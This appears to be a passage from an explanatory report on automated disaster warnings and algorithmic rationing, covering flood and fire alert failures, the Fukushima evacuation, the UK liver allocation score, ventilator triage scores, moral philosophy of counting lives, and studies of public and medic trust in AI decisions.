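| Disaster | Missing data | Wrong judgement | Unclear authority | Failed equipment | Would a trigger have helped? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valencia | No flow warning for two and a half hours | Focus on the dam, debate over wording | Doubts about legal powers | Gauge lost at 18:55 | Probably |
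| Ahr valley | Forecast fell, then rose | Late evacuation order | Administrator had delegated command | Gauge lost at 20:45 | Probably, if tied to the afternoon forecast |
| Lahaina | Poor picture of the fire's spread | Disputed choice not to use sirens | Less important | Power and phone networks | Doubtful |
| West Altadena | Aircraft grounded | West treated as less urgent | Several agencies shared responsibility | Less important | Probably, but it needed a rule for wind-driven fire |
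| Kerr County | Little measurement upstream | Officials not ready overnight | Dispatcher needed approval | No sirens, poor phone coverage | Yes, where an alert could reach people |

Triggers look most useful where someone had the information but nobody acted on it, and much less useful where the equipment that would carry the alert has failed. In Lahaina, a siren wouldn't have needed a phone network, but it couldn't have shown people which way to run. In Kerr County, a trigger on the river gauge at Hunt would have been too late for Camp Mystic, the girls' summer camp upstream where 27 campers and counsellors died. A siren at the camp tied to the 1:14 warning could have woken them well before the water reached the cabins.

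### When evacuating was the mistake

After the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, the government ordered everyone within 20 kilometres to leave, including patients who couldn't walk. Futaba Hospital, about five kilometres from the plant, had several hundred patients, and many more people lived in the care home beside it. One group spent about ten hours on buses without proper medical care, travelling more than 200 kilometres to a school gymnasium instead of another hospital. Around 50 patients and residents died during the evacuation or soon afterwards. Tanigawa and colleagues (*The Lancet*, 2012) attributed the deaths to cold, dehydration and the worsening of existing illnesses. No evacuee is known to have died of acute radiation sickness.

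Nomura and colleagues reported in 2013 that residents of five nursing homes in the nearby city of Minamisoma died at about 2.7 times the usual rate after the evacuation. The increase varied greatly between homes, which suggests that much of the harm came from how staff and authorities moved residents and cared for them on arrival.

Murakami and colleagues (2015) asked whether the residents and staff of nursing homes in that city would have been safer staying. They estimated the total life expectancy lost in each case:

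| Choice | Days of life lost, all residents and staff together |
| --- | --- |
| The actual, rapid evacuation | 11,000 |
| Staying, with a radiation dose of 100 millisieverts each | 5,800 |
| Staying, with a dose of 20 millisieverts each | 1,100 |
| A slower evacuation with proper preparation | 27 |

Officials in March 2011 didn't know what the doses would be, and the reactors could have released far more radiation. The area was also losing staff and supplies, so staying would have carried other dangers. Even so, the estimates suggest that the best choice was to prepare first and then leave.

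An automatic order based on a radiation reading would probably have put the same patients on the same unsuitable buses, perhaps sooner. In the flood-siren formula, C is the harm of acting needlessly. C is small for an alert telling people to go upstairs, but it can be several deaths when frail patients are evacuated, so evacuating them requires much stronger evidence of danger or a safer way to move them. An automatic trigger could still alert a hospital to call in staff and find receiving beds while its managers decide whether anyone should move.

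### Alerts sent by mistake

On 13 January 2018, people across Hawaii received a phone alert warning of an incoming ballistic missile and telling them to take shelter. The state took 38 minutes to send a correction to phones. A supervisor had run an unannounced drill using a recording that included the words "this is not a drill". The officer who sent the alert told investigators he had believed the attack was real. He could send it without a second person's approval, and the agency had no correction ready. Afterwards, Hawaii required two people to authorise an alert.

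Requiring a second person's approval is sensible for missile warnings, which are extremely rare and frighten a whole state when they are wrong. But in Kerr County, waiting for that approval delayed a real warning. A service can partly avoid this trade-off by requiring approval only for the alerts most likely to cause harm if they are false.

Los Angeles County sent a different kind of false alert on 9 January 2025, less than two days after the late order in west Altadena. Staff meant to warn people near a fire on the county's western edge, but the evacuation warning went to nearly ten million people. A report by the congressman Robert Garcia found that staff had selected the right area and that the software had probably failed to save it when the network was disrupted. The warning didn't name a place, so people far from any fire couldn't tell that it wasn't meant for them. The decision to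 send a warning was sound, and an automatic trigger using the same software could have failed in the same way.

### Do false alarms make people ignore the next warning?

Officials often worry that people will start ignoring warnings if they get too many. The evidence is mixed, and most of it comes from tornado warnings in the United States, which are frequent enough for researchers to compare places.

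Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people where the false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings not followed by a tornado, was one standard deviation higher. The study measured deaths rather than what people said they would do, though the places may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. In a survey by Trainor and colleagues (2015), people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter. But their own sense of how often warnings were false hardly matched the real rate, so it is unclear how false alarms changed their behaviour.

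Lim and colleagues (2019) surveyed people in the south-eastern United States and concluded that fears of false alarms making the public complacent may be overblown. Similarly, Dow and Cutter (1998) studied coastal residents of the Carolinas who had been told to leave for a hurricane that did little damage where they lived. When another hurricane came a few weeks later, the earlier false alarm wasn't a major reason for staying. People may forgive a mistaken hurricane forecast more easily than a false siren because they can watch the storm change course.

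A small loss of trust doesn't justify waiting until a flood is certain. Suppose the only harm from a needless siren is that one person in 50 ignores the next one, which is for a real flood. The harm C is then one-fiftieth of M, the extra harm a flood does when nobody is warned, and the formula gives a threshold of 1/51, or about 2%. The threshold would be higher if people lost trust faster or if the siren also sent them onto dangerous roads.

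Officials can also be late when there have been too few warnings for people to grow tired of them. In the French department of Aude in October 2018, forecasters raised the alert from orange to red only at 6 a.m., after several towns had flooded. Fifteen people died. *VigiFlood* (2020) notes that the department had received only three orange warnings for rain and floods earlier that year.

Public anger can push officials the other way. Rosa Álvarez, who leads a group of bereaved families in Valencia, thinks coordination has improved because nobody wants to repeat Mazón's conduct, according to Europa Press' *Asociaciones víctimas dana ante ES-Alert en nuevas dana* (2026). But fear of blame evidently doesn't guarantee a timely warning. Cerrada (2026) reports in *Las víctimas de la DANA estallan por la "tardanza" del ES-Alert* that an alert in Valencia in September 2026 arrived at 22:08, after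 streets and ground floors had flooded.

### Tying alerts to a measurement

Texas passed a law in September 2025 that requires sirens in flood-prone places in the area hit that July. A siren solves the equipment problem, but someone still has to sound it unless it is connected to a gauge or a forecast. The Associated Press reported in July 2025 that Comfort, a small town downstream of Kerr County, already had a siren that sounds automatically when a gauge on a nearby creek reaches a set level, and that firefighters can also sound it by hand. Nobody in Comfort died in the flood, but the siren doesn't fully explain that, because the town also had more time than the camps upstream.

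The American system for flash floods automates a different step. A trained forecaster decides whether to issue a warning, and the most serious warnings then go to phones automatically, without the county official's approval that caused delay in Kerr County. In Spain, the basin authority had the gauges but no power to issue public alerts. Letting it issue them when the gauges reach a few set levels would be a smaller change than letting software decide, though its staff would need to know how a flow of 264 cubic metres a second would affect a street in Paiporta.

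Fires are harder because no single gauge can show that a neighbourhood is in danger. In 2005, Cova and colleagues proposed a method that starts from how long a community needs to evacuate. A computer model uses fuel, slope and wind to draw a line around the community, placed so that a fire would take that long to travel from the line to the community. If the fire reaches the line, people should leave. Stronger wind moves the line outwards. In west Altadena, wind carried embers far ahead of the flames, so the line might have needed to include the whole neighbourhood from the start.

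None of these arrangements sends an evacuation order automatically and gives an official the chance to stop it. Such a rule would be easiest to defend for moving upstairs or leaving a river bank, where a needless order does little harm. For a hospital, it could instead start the preparations automatically and leave the decision to move patients to the people who know which of them could survive the journey.

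## Is it enough that a system saves more lives overall?

An automatic alert would probably have saved lives in Valencia. The usual argument for letting software decide is that fewer people would die than if a human decided. But handing the decision to software also changes which people die, and a lower death toll doesn't make every decision behind it acceptable.

### Seven extra deaths

Suppose fires and floods endanger 1,000 people in one district over a season. If the rescue commander decides whom to help first, 100 of them die. If an algorithm decides, 30 of those 100 survive, but 10 people the commander would have saved die, so the total is 80 deaths.

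Now suppose the algorithm decides but the commander can override it. He rescues 8 of the 10. He also overrides some good decisions, and 15 of the 30 die after all.

| Deaths among | Commander | Algorithm | Algorithm with overrides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 30 only the algorithm would save | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| The 10 only the commander would save | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| People neither would save | 70 | 70 | 70 |
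| Total | 100 | 80 | 87 |

The commander's overrides cause seven more deaths than they prevent. In total, 15 people die because he stepped in, and their families could fairly ask why he had the power to do so.

One answer is that the table omits some benefits of the override. Residents might obey evacuation orders more readily if they knew a person could intervene, and a commander who still makes decisions will be more useful when the server fails. If these effects save more than seven lives, the override reduces deaths overall, but the service would need evidence that they save that many.

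If the count is complete, a defender of the override has to say what was wrong with the algorithm's decisions apart from the number of deaths. People who call a single decision unacceptable may mean several different things:

- Anyone could have seen the error. The software sends the only boat to a house that a neighbour knows is empty.
- The objective hides a value judgement. The software minimises deaths within 24 hours, so it passes over a man with crushed legs who will die on the third day. It is working as designed, but somebody chose the 24 hours.
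- The losses fall on one group. Each decision looks defensible, but all ten people the algorithm loses live on the same hillside, where phone coverage is poor.
- Nobody can give the person a reason. A woman asks why the ambulance went to another house first, and the only answer is that her husband scored 0.41 and the other patient 0.43.

Correcting an obvious error saves lives, so it is consistent with saving the most lives overall. The other complaints can remain even when the algorithm has saved as many people as possible.

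### Britain's liver score

Liver allocation in the UK is a real example with years of data. On 20 March 2018, the UK began offering most livers from brain-dead donors through a national scheme that ranks patients by a Transplant Benefit Score. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* explains that the score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. Statistical models estimate how long the patient would live with that liver and without a transplant, and the score is the difference. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

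One fault was that adding liver cancer to a patient's details, with everything else unchanged, made the models predict a longer life without a transplant (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*). Cancer patients therefore scored low, and for most of the first three years they rarely got a liver through the score.

No single number in the models showed this error. The scheme used separate models for patients with and without cancer, built from different data, so the problem appeared only when someone compared the models' predictions for the same patient. The scheme's monitoring committee had noticed that cancer patients were getting few offers, and NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, records that its advisers agreed in November 2019 to review these patients' access. The updated models arrived in October 2022.

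The other fault was that the score worked against younger patients. A score based on years gained should favour them, since they have more years to gain. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain that the opposite happened because the models count survival only up to five years.

In an invented example, a 62-year-old would live one year without a liver transplant and 12 with one, while a 32-year-old would live three years without and 33 with. The transplant would give the older patient 11 more years and the younger one 30. If only the first five years of survival count, those gains shrink to four years and two, and the older patient gets the liver.

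Several of the researchers behind the cancer finding later modelled the scores of 1,808 patients from the Scottish transplant unit in Edinburgh, combining their records with synthetic data. Patients aged 60 or over had a median score of 1,317, compared with 706 for those aged 25 to 49, although the two groups' liver disease was equally severe on the standard British measure.

| Median predicted survival within five years | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
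| --- | --- | --- |
| Without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| With a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |

The cap makes survival after a transplant look almost the same for older and younger patients, so the score mostly measures who will die soonest without one. Some older patients could score high enough for a likely offer while their disease was still too mild to qualify for the waiting list, but many younger patients had to become critically ill before they scored that high.

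A rule that helps the person in most immediate danger is defensible. If the predictions are right, the older patient may die within months while the younger one can wait for another liver. (The researchers doubted the predictions' accuracy, partly because of biases in the waiting-list data.) But nobody had openly chosen that rule over one that maximises years of life. According to Narayanan and colleagues, the developers set the cap at five years because they had no data for a longer period. A patient group had warned in 2015 that the cap would undervalue younger patients.

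Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with several genetic conditions, discovered by accident that the score existed. Narayanan and colleagues, drawing on a Financial Times investigation, report that her liver doctors knew little about it and that the health service repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand it. Her doctors couldn't override the score, and she had no way to appeal. But a surgeon who had studied the score built a web application that let her see how it treated patients like her. She could enter a different age and see what changed without needing to understand the statistics.

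### How many lives did the score save?

The scheme's defenders can cite *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, which reports that deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years and survival after transplants did not worsen.

The longer record is less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Afterwards, the share was between 6% and 12%, depending on the year. The pandemic disrupted transplants in some of those years. The scheme also replaced regional lists with a national one, which might have saved lives even with a much simpler score. So the benefit that would have to outweigh any unfairness to younger patients is uncertain.

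A reader who replied to Narayanan and colleagues objected that they were blaming the new rule for a problem every rule has. Livers are scarce, the previous system also used a statistical formula, and doctors have medical reasons to be cautious about early transplants for some young cancer patients. This is a good reply to anyone who wants no rule at all, but it doesn't show that the five-year cap was a good rule.

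A formal review in 2025 recommended that the scheme stop using age as an unadjusted variable and immediately introduce appeals over priority, according to *NLOS*, a response from PSC Support, a charity for people with a chronic bile duct disease. The charity also complained that changes agreed more than five years earlier still hadn't happened. In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that implementation would follow.

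### Rationing ventilators

In 2020, American hospitals feared they would run out of ventilators. States wrote or revised crisis standards of care, the rules for rationing treatment in an emergency. *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* describes how these rules replaced first come, first served with priority for the patients most likely to survive. Most of the rules used the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), a score based on blood pressure, blood oxygen, kidney and liver function, platelets and consciousness, and gave higher priority to patients with lower scores. A nurse can calculate the score on paper, so the problems it raised didn't depend on AI.

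*Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* examined 498 adults in intensive care whom staff had scored for priority in case of a shortage. Black patients were nearly twice as likely as all other patients to be in the lowest priority group. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* examined a larger group of 2,320 patients at five hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. It found that Black patients were more likely than white patients to have a score of 6 or more, but Hispanic patients were not.

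These figures could mean that Black patients arrived sicker and were more likely to die. In that case, the rule might save the most lives while further burdening people who already had worse health, and fairness would conflict with the number of lives saved. The figures could also mean that the score overestimated Black patients' risk. The rule would then refuse ventilators to people who had a better chance of survival than the patients ahead of them, which would be unfair and would also save fewer lives than it could.

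Some evidence suggests that the score overestimated Black patients' risk of death. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* found that Black patients had higher scores but no significant difference in hospital deaths, though that study alone could have missed a modest difference. Ashana and colleagues (2021), using a much larger set of hospital records, found that the score predicted more deaths among Black patients than occurred. Removing creatinine, a measure of kidney function, from the score reduced the error. Creatinine can be high because of sudden kidney failure or because of long-standing kidney disease, which is more common among Black Americans. None of these studies observed patients losing ventilators under the rules, so they show only what rationing might have done.

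The evidence on disability comes mostly from the wording of the rules and the complaints about them. An Alabama plan from 2010 listed severe intellectual disability as a condition that could make someone a poor candidate for a ventilator. Disability groups complained to the federal government, and in April 2020 the state agreed not to use the plan. In England, official guidance in March 2020 told hospitals to assess adults with a frailty scale. Within days, the institute that wrote the guidance added that doctors shouldn't use the scale for younger people or people with stable disabilities such as cerebral palsy. SOFA has a similar weakness. Its measure of consciousness includes speech, so a person who has never been able to speak can score worse without being any less likely to survive.

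### Do the numbers count?

The simplest argument for the algorithm in the invented district is that each death is equally bad, so 80 deaths are better than 87 or 100. Its supporters can also reply to the ten people whom the commander would have saved that they seem to have a special complaint only because he was in charge first. If the algorithm had been in charge for years, replacing it with the commander would save those ten, but 30 others would die.

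Even people who think rescuers should save the greater number usually object to killing some people to save more. A surgeon can't take one healthy person's organs to save five patients. Germany's constitutional court applied a similar principle in 2006 when it struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked passenger plane to save people on the ground. Sending the only boat to one house instead of another is a failure to rescue, so there is a stronger case for saving the greater number. Ordering frail patients onto a bus for ten hours, as happened at Fukushima, is closer to causing their deaths.

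The philosopher John Taurek denied that the number of people saved matters in itself. In "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977), he imagined a drug that could save either one person who needed all of it or five who each needed a fifth. Each of the six could lose only one life, so nobody would suffer five deaths. Taurek would toss a coin to give everyone an equal chance. If the district tossed a coin between the commander and the algorithm, there would be 90 deaths on average.

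Many philosophers find this hard to accept, because it seems to imply that a coin toss would be just as fair with a million people on one side. Taurek did make an exception. He thought a coastguard captain could have a duty to rescue the larger group if the boat belonged to everyone in danger and they would all have agreed to that policy beforehand. Fire engines and flood sirens are public property too, so his argument has less force against a public service than against someone giving away their own medicine.

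T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), also refused to add up different people's losses. He tested a rule by asking whether anyone could reasonably reject it, and compared objections one person at a time. This prevents a large number of small benefits from outweighing a death. This matters for disaster software because, as Johannssen notes, an algorithm might also outperform people by reducing economic losses. Software that let one resident die to save enough warehouses would fail Scanlon's test even if it reduced total losses.

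When everyone stands to lose their life, comparing people one at a time produces a tie. Scanlon thought the extra people should break it. If ten of the 30 balance the ten in the other group, 20 people remain, and their lives would make no difference to the decision if the district still treated the groups as tied. Critics such as Michael Otsuka reply that this is an indirect way of adding up lives.

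A weighted lottery would be a compromise, giving the 30 a three-in-four chance of getting the system that saves them and the ten a one-in-four chance of getting theirs. The expected number of deaths is 85, compared with 87 under the commander's overrides. So even someone who thinks the ten deserve a chance of rescue would need another reason to prefer the overrides.

### The person in front of the commander

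The commander might override the system because he can see the person he is about to lose. In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling observed that people will give generously to save one named child but resist a small tax that would prevent several deaths among strangers. The commander knows whom his overrides rescued, but he may never find out who died because a boat arrived late somewhere else.

Some philosophers think this is more than sentiment. Suppose a trapped man will certainly drown without the boat, while 200 people upstream each face a 1% risk of dying if it doesn't go to them. His claim to the boat is much stronger than that of any one person upstream. But if the boat goes to him, on average two of the 200 will die, and their deaths will be just as real as his would have been. Being able to see the man gives the commander a good reason to check whether the software has missed something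 about him, but not to treat his life as worth more than two others.

### Agreeing to the rule beforehand

People could instead choose the rule before they know whom it will harm. If each of the 1,000 residents faces the same risk, the chance of dying is 10% under the commander, 8% under the algorithm and 8.7% with overrides. Residents who care only about surviving would choose the algorithm, including those who later turn out to be among the ten.

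This works only if residents share the risk. Suppose 100 of them live on the hillside, and all ten of the algorithm's extra losses happen there, while all its gains happen elsewhere. The risk on the hillside rises from 10% to 20%, and everyone else's falls to about 6.7%. Total deaths are still 80, but hillside residents who know the figures would have an obvious reason to refuse the algorithm.

One response is to ask what people would choose if they didn't know where they lived. John Harsanyi thought people in this position would choose the best average outcome, which favours the algorithm. John Rawls thought they would give priority to whoever did worst, which might not favour it. So this thought experiment doesn't settle the disagreement.

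A rule that favours the old might treat everyone alike over a lifetime, because most young people eventually grow old. But someone born with liver disease may not live long enough to benefit. A rule that favours one race doesn't even out over a lifetime, because people don't change race as they age.

### When people apply the rule

Human triage rules also leave some people untreated. Under START, a common American method for mass-casualty incidents, a rescuer who finds an adult not breathing opens the airway. If breathing doesn't start, the rescuer moves on to the next patient. On an ordinary day, the same rescuer would begin chest compressions. Moving on gives up a small chance of saving one person for a better chance of saving several.

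If a machine gave the same instruction for the same reason, the patient would be no worse off. Some of the difference is in how easy the rule is to explain. A paramedic can explain START to a family in a sentence, but the liver score has 28 variables. A computer could also apply START, and a committee of doctors could use a rule that no patient could understand.

A person can depart from the rule, though. A paramedic might notice that a man who appears not to be breathing has an obstruction she can clear in five seconds. She might also spend ten minutes on a child with no chance of surviving while two adults bleed to death. Narayanan and colleagues note that before the algorithm, individual doctors chose transplant patients with little formal reasoning or accountability, so patients didn't necessarily get better explanations then.

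The most important difference may be that a program repeats the same mistakes everywhere it is used, while a hundred commanders make different ones. The cancer fault affected patients across the UK for years. But consistent errors also leave a pattern that statisticians can find, and engineers can then correct them everywhere at once. If a hundred commanders each slightly undervalued older victims, that bias would be much harder to detect or correct.

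### Constraints, vetoes and public deliberation

A service can add a constraint to the algorithm's objective, such as a limit on how much worse off any neighbourhood may be. Suppose the constrained algorithm saves 25 of the 30 but loses six people instead of ten, so that 81 people die instead of 80. The council can see before the next flood that treating the hillside more fairly would mean one more death, and can debate whether to accept that.

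The liver scheme already has such a constraint. Some patients suffer badly from conditions that don't give them a high risk of death, such as constant itching that prevents sleep. The scheme randomly assigns about a tenth of the livers that reach its main stage to these patients. In the first ninety months, it assigned them 491 of 4,910 livers, and they received transplants from 209 of those.

Narayanan and colleagues suggest that better data and a constraint on the ages of recipients could reduce the bias. They are less keen on deleting age from the models, since removing a sensitive variable often fails to remove its effect and can make matters worse. Constraints also require someone to foresee the problem, and nobody would have written one for the false cancer prediction before discovering it.

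A human veto can catch problems that nobody foresaw. It increases deaths overall only if the person using it is wrong more often than right when a life depends on the decision. The invented commander was right in 8 such cases and wrong in 15. Suppose he could intervene only when he knew a fact that the software lacked, such as that a bridge was down. If he then saved six of the ten and lost only two of the 30, deaths would fall to 76, fewer than with the algorithm alone. The service would have to check his record, because the Swedish dispatchers presumably also thought they had good reasons to override their software, and they were probably wrong more often than it was.

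Another option is to leave some cases entirely to people. Transplant centres still choose who receives livers from donors whose hearts have stopped. These livers accounted for about a quarter of deceased-donor transplants in the scheme's first ninety months. PSC Support calls this arrangement a lifeline for some patients whom the national score disadvantages, and wants to keep it until the replacement has proved fair.

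Public deliberation is a good way to choose the values, because doctors and engineers have no special authority to decide how much a young person's future should count. The British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) invited patients to give their views on the scheme. Seven patient groups responded jointly in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), asking for an independent review of the algorithm, a clear explanation of the calculation, a fresh look at how it weights age, and more weight for quality of life while waiting. Some patients had described having suicidal thoughts while on the list.

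Any rule that considers quality of life needs careful wording. Giving priority to people who are suffering now could help them, but counting the quality of each year after treatment, as some health systems do, can give disabled people lower priority.

Deliberation is slow and doesn't guarantee that anyone listens. The 2015 warning about the five-year cap came before the scheme started, and the cap survived for years. Narayanan and colleagues also describe an American kidney-allocation system that took a decade to develop with extensive public participation, while a much worse system remained in use. A majority could also knowingly vote for a rule that burdens people on the hillside, so public approval alone wouldn't make the rule fair.

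### Should software handle moral trade-offs?

SAPEA has reasons besides accuracy for advising against using AI for moral choices and trade-offs. Many of the values at stake are abstract and hard to quantify, and software can't take part in the democratic debate through which people settle conflicts between them. SAPEA adds that officials who routinely delegate hard choices may become worse at making them. It wants authorities to define in advance where a system morally ought to operate as well as where it technically can, an idea it takes from work on meaningful human control. The Civil Protection Knowledge Network reports that the European Commission's chief scientific advisers welcomed SAPEA's review and stressed that AI tools must not replace inclusive decision-making.

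The best reply is that someone still has to make the trade-off if software doesn't. If the district keeps its commander, he decides who waits for the boat, using values that nobody has examined, and 20 more people die. Residents could instead debate those values beforehand and have software apply what they decided, so the software wouldn't need to deliberate. Narayanan and colleagues, who are wary of the utilitarian reasoning built into such systems, accept that having to state the criteria precisely can improve the ethical debate.

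This reply is strong for decisions that come up often and vary little, such as which of two similar patients gets the next ambulance, but weaker when a flood forces a choice nobody has discussed, such as between a school and a hospital. It also depends on the software using the objective people agreed to. With the liver score, people discussed years of life, but the developers used five-year survival instead because they had the data for it. Testing the score on a few invented patients of different ages would have revealed the difference before the first liver was offered.

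## What do the public and emergency workers accept?

Residents could agree on the values that rescue software should follow and still object to the software making the decision. Their acceptance matters in practice because an evacuation order can't protect residents who ignore it. But it doesn't settle which system is right, since people can accept a dangerous system or reject one that would save them. Most of the evidence comes from online experiments, with a few studies of medics and emergency managers.

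### Machines that decide who lives

*People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies. In most of them, the researchers described a life-or-death decision and told some participants that a person would make it and others that a machine would. Participants rated how acceptable this was from 1 to 5. Each study in the table had about 240 participants from the United States and Canada, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

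| Decision | Outcome | Person decides | Machine decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Life-or-death choices while driving | Not given | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole | Not given | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Drone strike on a terrorist | Misses him and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| Risky surgery on a child | The child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| The same surgery | The child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

In one scenario, surgery could cure a child's paralysis but had a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody could reach his parents. People found a doctor whose patient died about as acceptable as a machine whose patient recovered. The comparison is slightly unfair to the machine, because only the version in which the child died described the doctor as compassionate and the machine as "totally lacking in emotional compassion".

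Participants also thought the machines less able to think and feel, and in the statistical analysis this explained much of their aversion. But when Bigman and Gray gave a machine an expressive voice and had it claim to experience emotions, people rated it slightly more able to feel but not clearly more acceptable.

People were more willing to involve a machine if a doctor made the final call. Of 100 people asked who should decide about the surgery, 64 chose a doctor advised by the machine, 32 chose a doctor alone and 4 chose the machine.

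A higher success rate also made people more willing to choose a machine, but only when they could compare it directly with a doctor's. When the doctor and the machine both had a success rate of 75%, 7% of participants chose the machine. When the machine's rate was 95%, 72% chose it, and the other 28% preferred a doctor whose decisions turned out badly five times as often. In a separate experiment, each participant rated only one decision-maker, and the higher success rate made no clear difference, even though everyone had read that doctors averaged 75%. So a town introducing flood-warning software may need to publish the software's record next to the duty officers' record, since a good figure alone may not persuade many people.

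A more recent survey of patients had similar results. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026) reports that accuracy mattered most and that a clinician's presence made people 18.4% more likely to choose an AI-assisted visit. But patients have time to make that choice for a medical visit, and they may not in an emergency.

### Before and after a mistake

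Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" in a 2015 paper. In five experiments, more than 2,000 participants chose between a statistical model and a human forecaster for tasks such as predicting how well business students would do. Their pay depended on the accuracy of the forecasts they chose. Before choosing, some saw the model's forecasts and results, some saw the human's, some saw both and some saw neither.

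People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake. This is a problem for flood sirens and cardiac-arrest alerts, because even a very good system will raise some false alarms, and the people who have to trust it will see them.

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite preference in 2019 and called it "algorithm appreciation". In one of their experiments, 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, received advice and could then revise their guess. Everyone got the same advice, but some believed it came from an algorithm and others from people. On average, participants moved their guesses about 45% of the way towards the algorithm's advice and 30% towards the human advice. In another experiment, national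 security professionals gave the algorithm's advice less weight than ordinary participants did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

The two papers are compatible. Logg and colleagues' participants hadn't watched the algorithm fail, and they kept control of the answer. Many of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants were also willing to choose the model when they hadn't seen it make mistakes. The task matters too, since guessing a weight has a correct answer and nobody dies if the guess is wrong. Bigman and Gray gave the machine the final call on a child's surgery, which is a much harder test of whether people will accept its decisions.

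A machine's lack of feelings can count in its favour. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 study by Candrian and Scherer in which people were more willing to delegate a decision to an AI than to another person. They saw the AI as easier to control and less likely to pursue its own interests.

Giving people some control may be enough to overcome the aversion. In a 2018 follow-up, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. An emergency service could therefore gain acceptance by giving officers a limited override.

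### Medics and machines that share their priorities

DARPA, the American military's research agency, is testing whether medics will delegate triage more readily to an AI that would make the same choices they would. DARPA's *In the Moment teams begin work* (2023) describes a programme that starts with small military units in remote places and moves on to mass-casualty events. According to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* by Kitware, one of the contractors, the second phase began in April 2025 and aims at delegation with the human out of the loop.

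The researchers choose problems on which experts disagree. They give a medic triage dilemmas to measure the medic's priorities, such as how much it matters whether a patient is responsible for the situation or belongs to the medic's own unit. They then configure an AI to decide in a similar way and ask how much the medic trusts its choices.

*ALIGN* (2025) shows how such a setting can change a decision. In its example, a thief is hurt more badly than a person who tried to stop him. With its ordinary settings, the AI treats the thief first. When the researchers tell it to give high priority to what people morally deserve, it treats the other person first because he has more "moral merit".

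*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports results from 64 American military medical staff, mostly combat medics. Each saw decisions by three AIs: one that shared their priorities, one that didn't, and one with no special settings. They tended to trust an AI more when its choices were closer to their own, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so agreement accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust.

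When medics had to delegate to either the matched AI or the one with no special settings, they chose the matched AI 85% of the time. Both options were machines, so medics who preferred the matched AI might still refuse to give it a decision they could make themselves.

British researchers ran a related trial in October 2025. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026 by Dstl, the UK defence laboratory, explains that participants reviewed the choices of a supposed lead medic and said whether they would delegate to that medic. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI. This design isolates the effect of shared priorities well, but it removes any aversion to machines, which the medics might well feel in the field. Dstl's account gives no results.

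Even a strong effect on trust would leave a moral problem. A medic who favours his own unit may trust an AI because it has the same bias, but his trust gives a wounded soldier from another unit no reason to feel reassured.

### What emergency managers will use

Emergency managers want help from AI with many parts of their work. Foubert, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Role of AI in Emergency Management*, interviewed 32 of them across the United States and identified 136 possible uses. This interest doesn't show that they would let software order an evacuation. The practitioners who spoke to Aspen Digital for its AIDE work wanted AI mostly to gather and analyse information.

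Emergency workers may tolerate more errors than researchers expect. Data-Smart City Solutions' *How AI Helps Cities Manage Disaster Response Data* describes exercises that Thomas Manzini, a researcher at Texas A&M University, ran with emergency practitioners in Florida. The practitioners were open to using information that was only 50% accurate if they could have it within a day. Their tolerance surprised Manzini, who had worried about the harm that errors might do.

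How good 50% accuracy is depends on the task. Manzini's team builds software that assesses damage to buildings and roads from drone images. If a building could have four levels of damage, random guessing would be right about 25% of the time, so 50% would be twice as good as chance. A map with many mistakes could still show which neighbourhood had the most damage, and crews could correct it when they arrived. A hospital manager deciding whether to move patients couldn't correct an error so easily.

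The exercises were also hypothetical, and the published account doesn't give the number of participants. During real calls, the dispatchers in Copenhagen had to respond to alerts that were usually wrong, and the alerts brought no clear benefit. Practitioners may be more patient with errors in an exercise than on a busy night.

### Alerts written by AI

In October 2026, Grist reported that an emergency manager in Alabama had used a chatbot to make a graphic about the winds from Hurricane Isaias. He wanted people in his county to take the risk seriously. The chatbot produced what he asked for, but the graphic was wrong, and a meteorologist noticed the error after the graphic was published.

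Most emergency agencies don't allow staff to use generative AI, but the experts Grist interviewed were sure that many staff already use it to write messages. Jeannette Sutton, who researches disaster warnings at the University at Albany, said that managers often come to her training sessions with good alerts they drafted in seconds with a chatbot. Rob Dale, who runs emergency management in Ingham County, Michigan, would let a chatbot draft an alert but would want to decide whether to send it.

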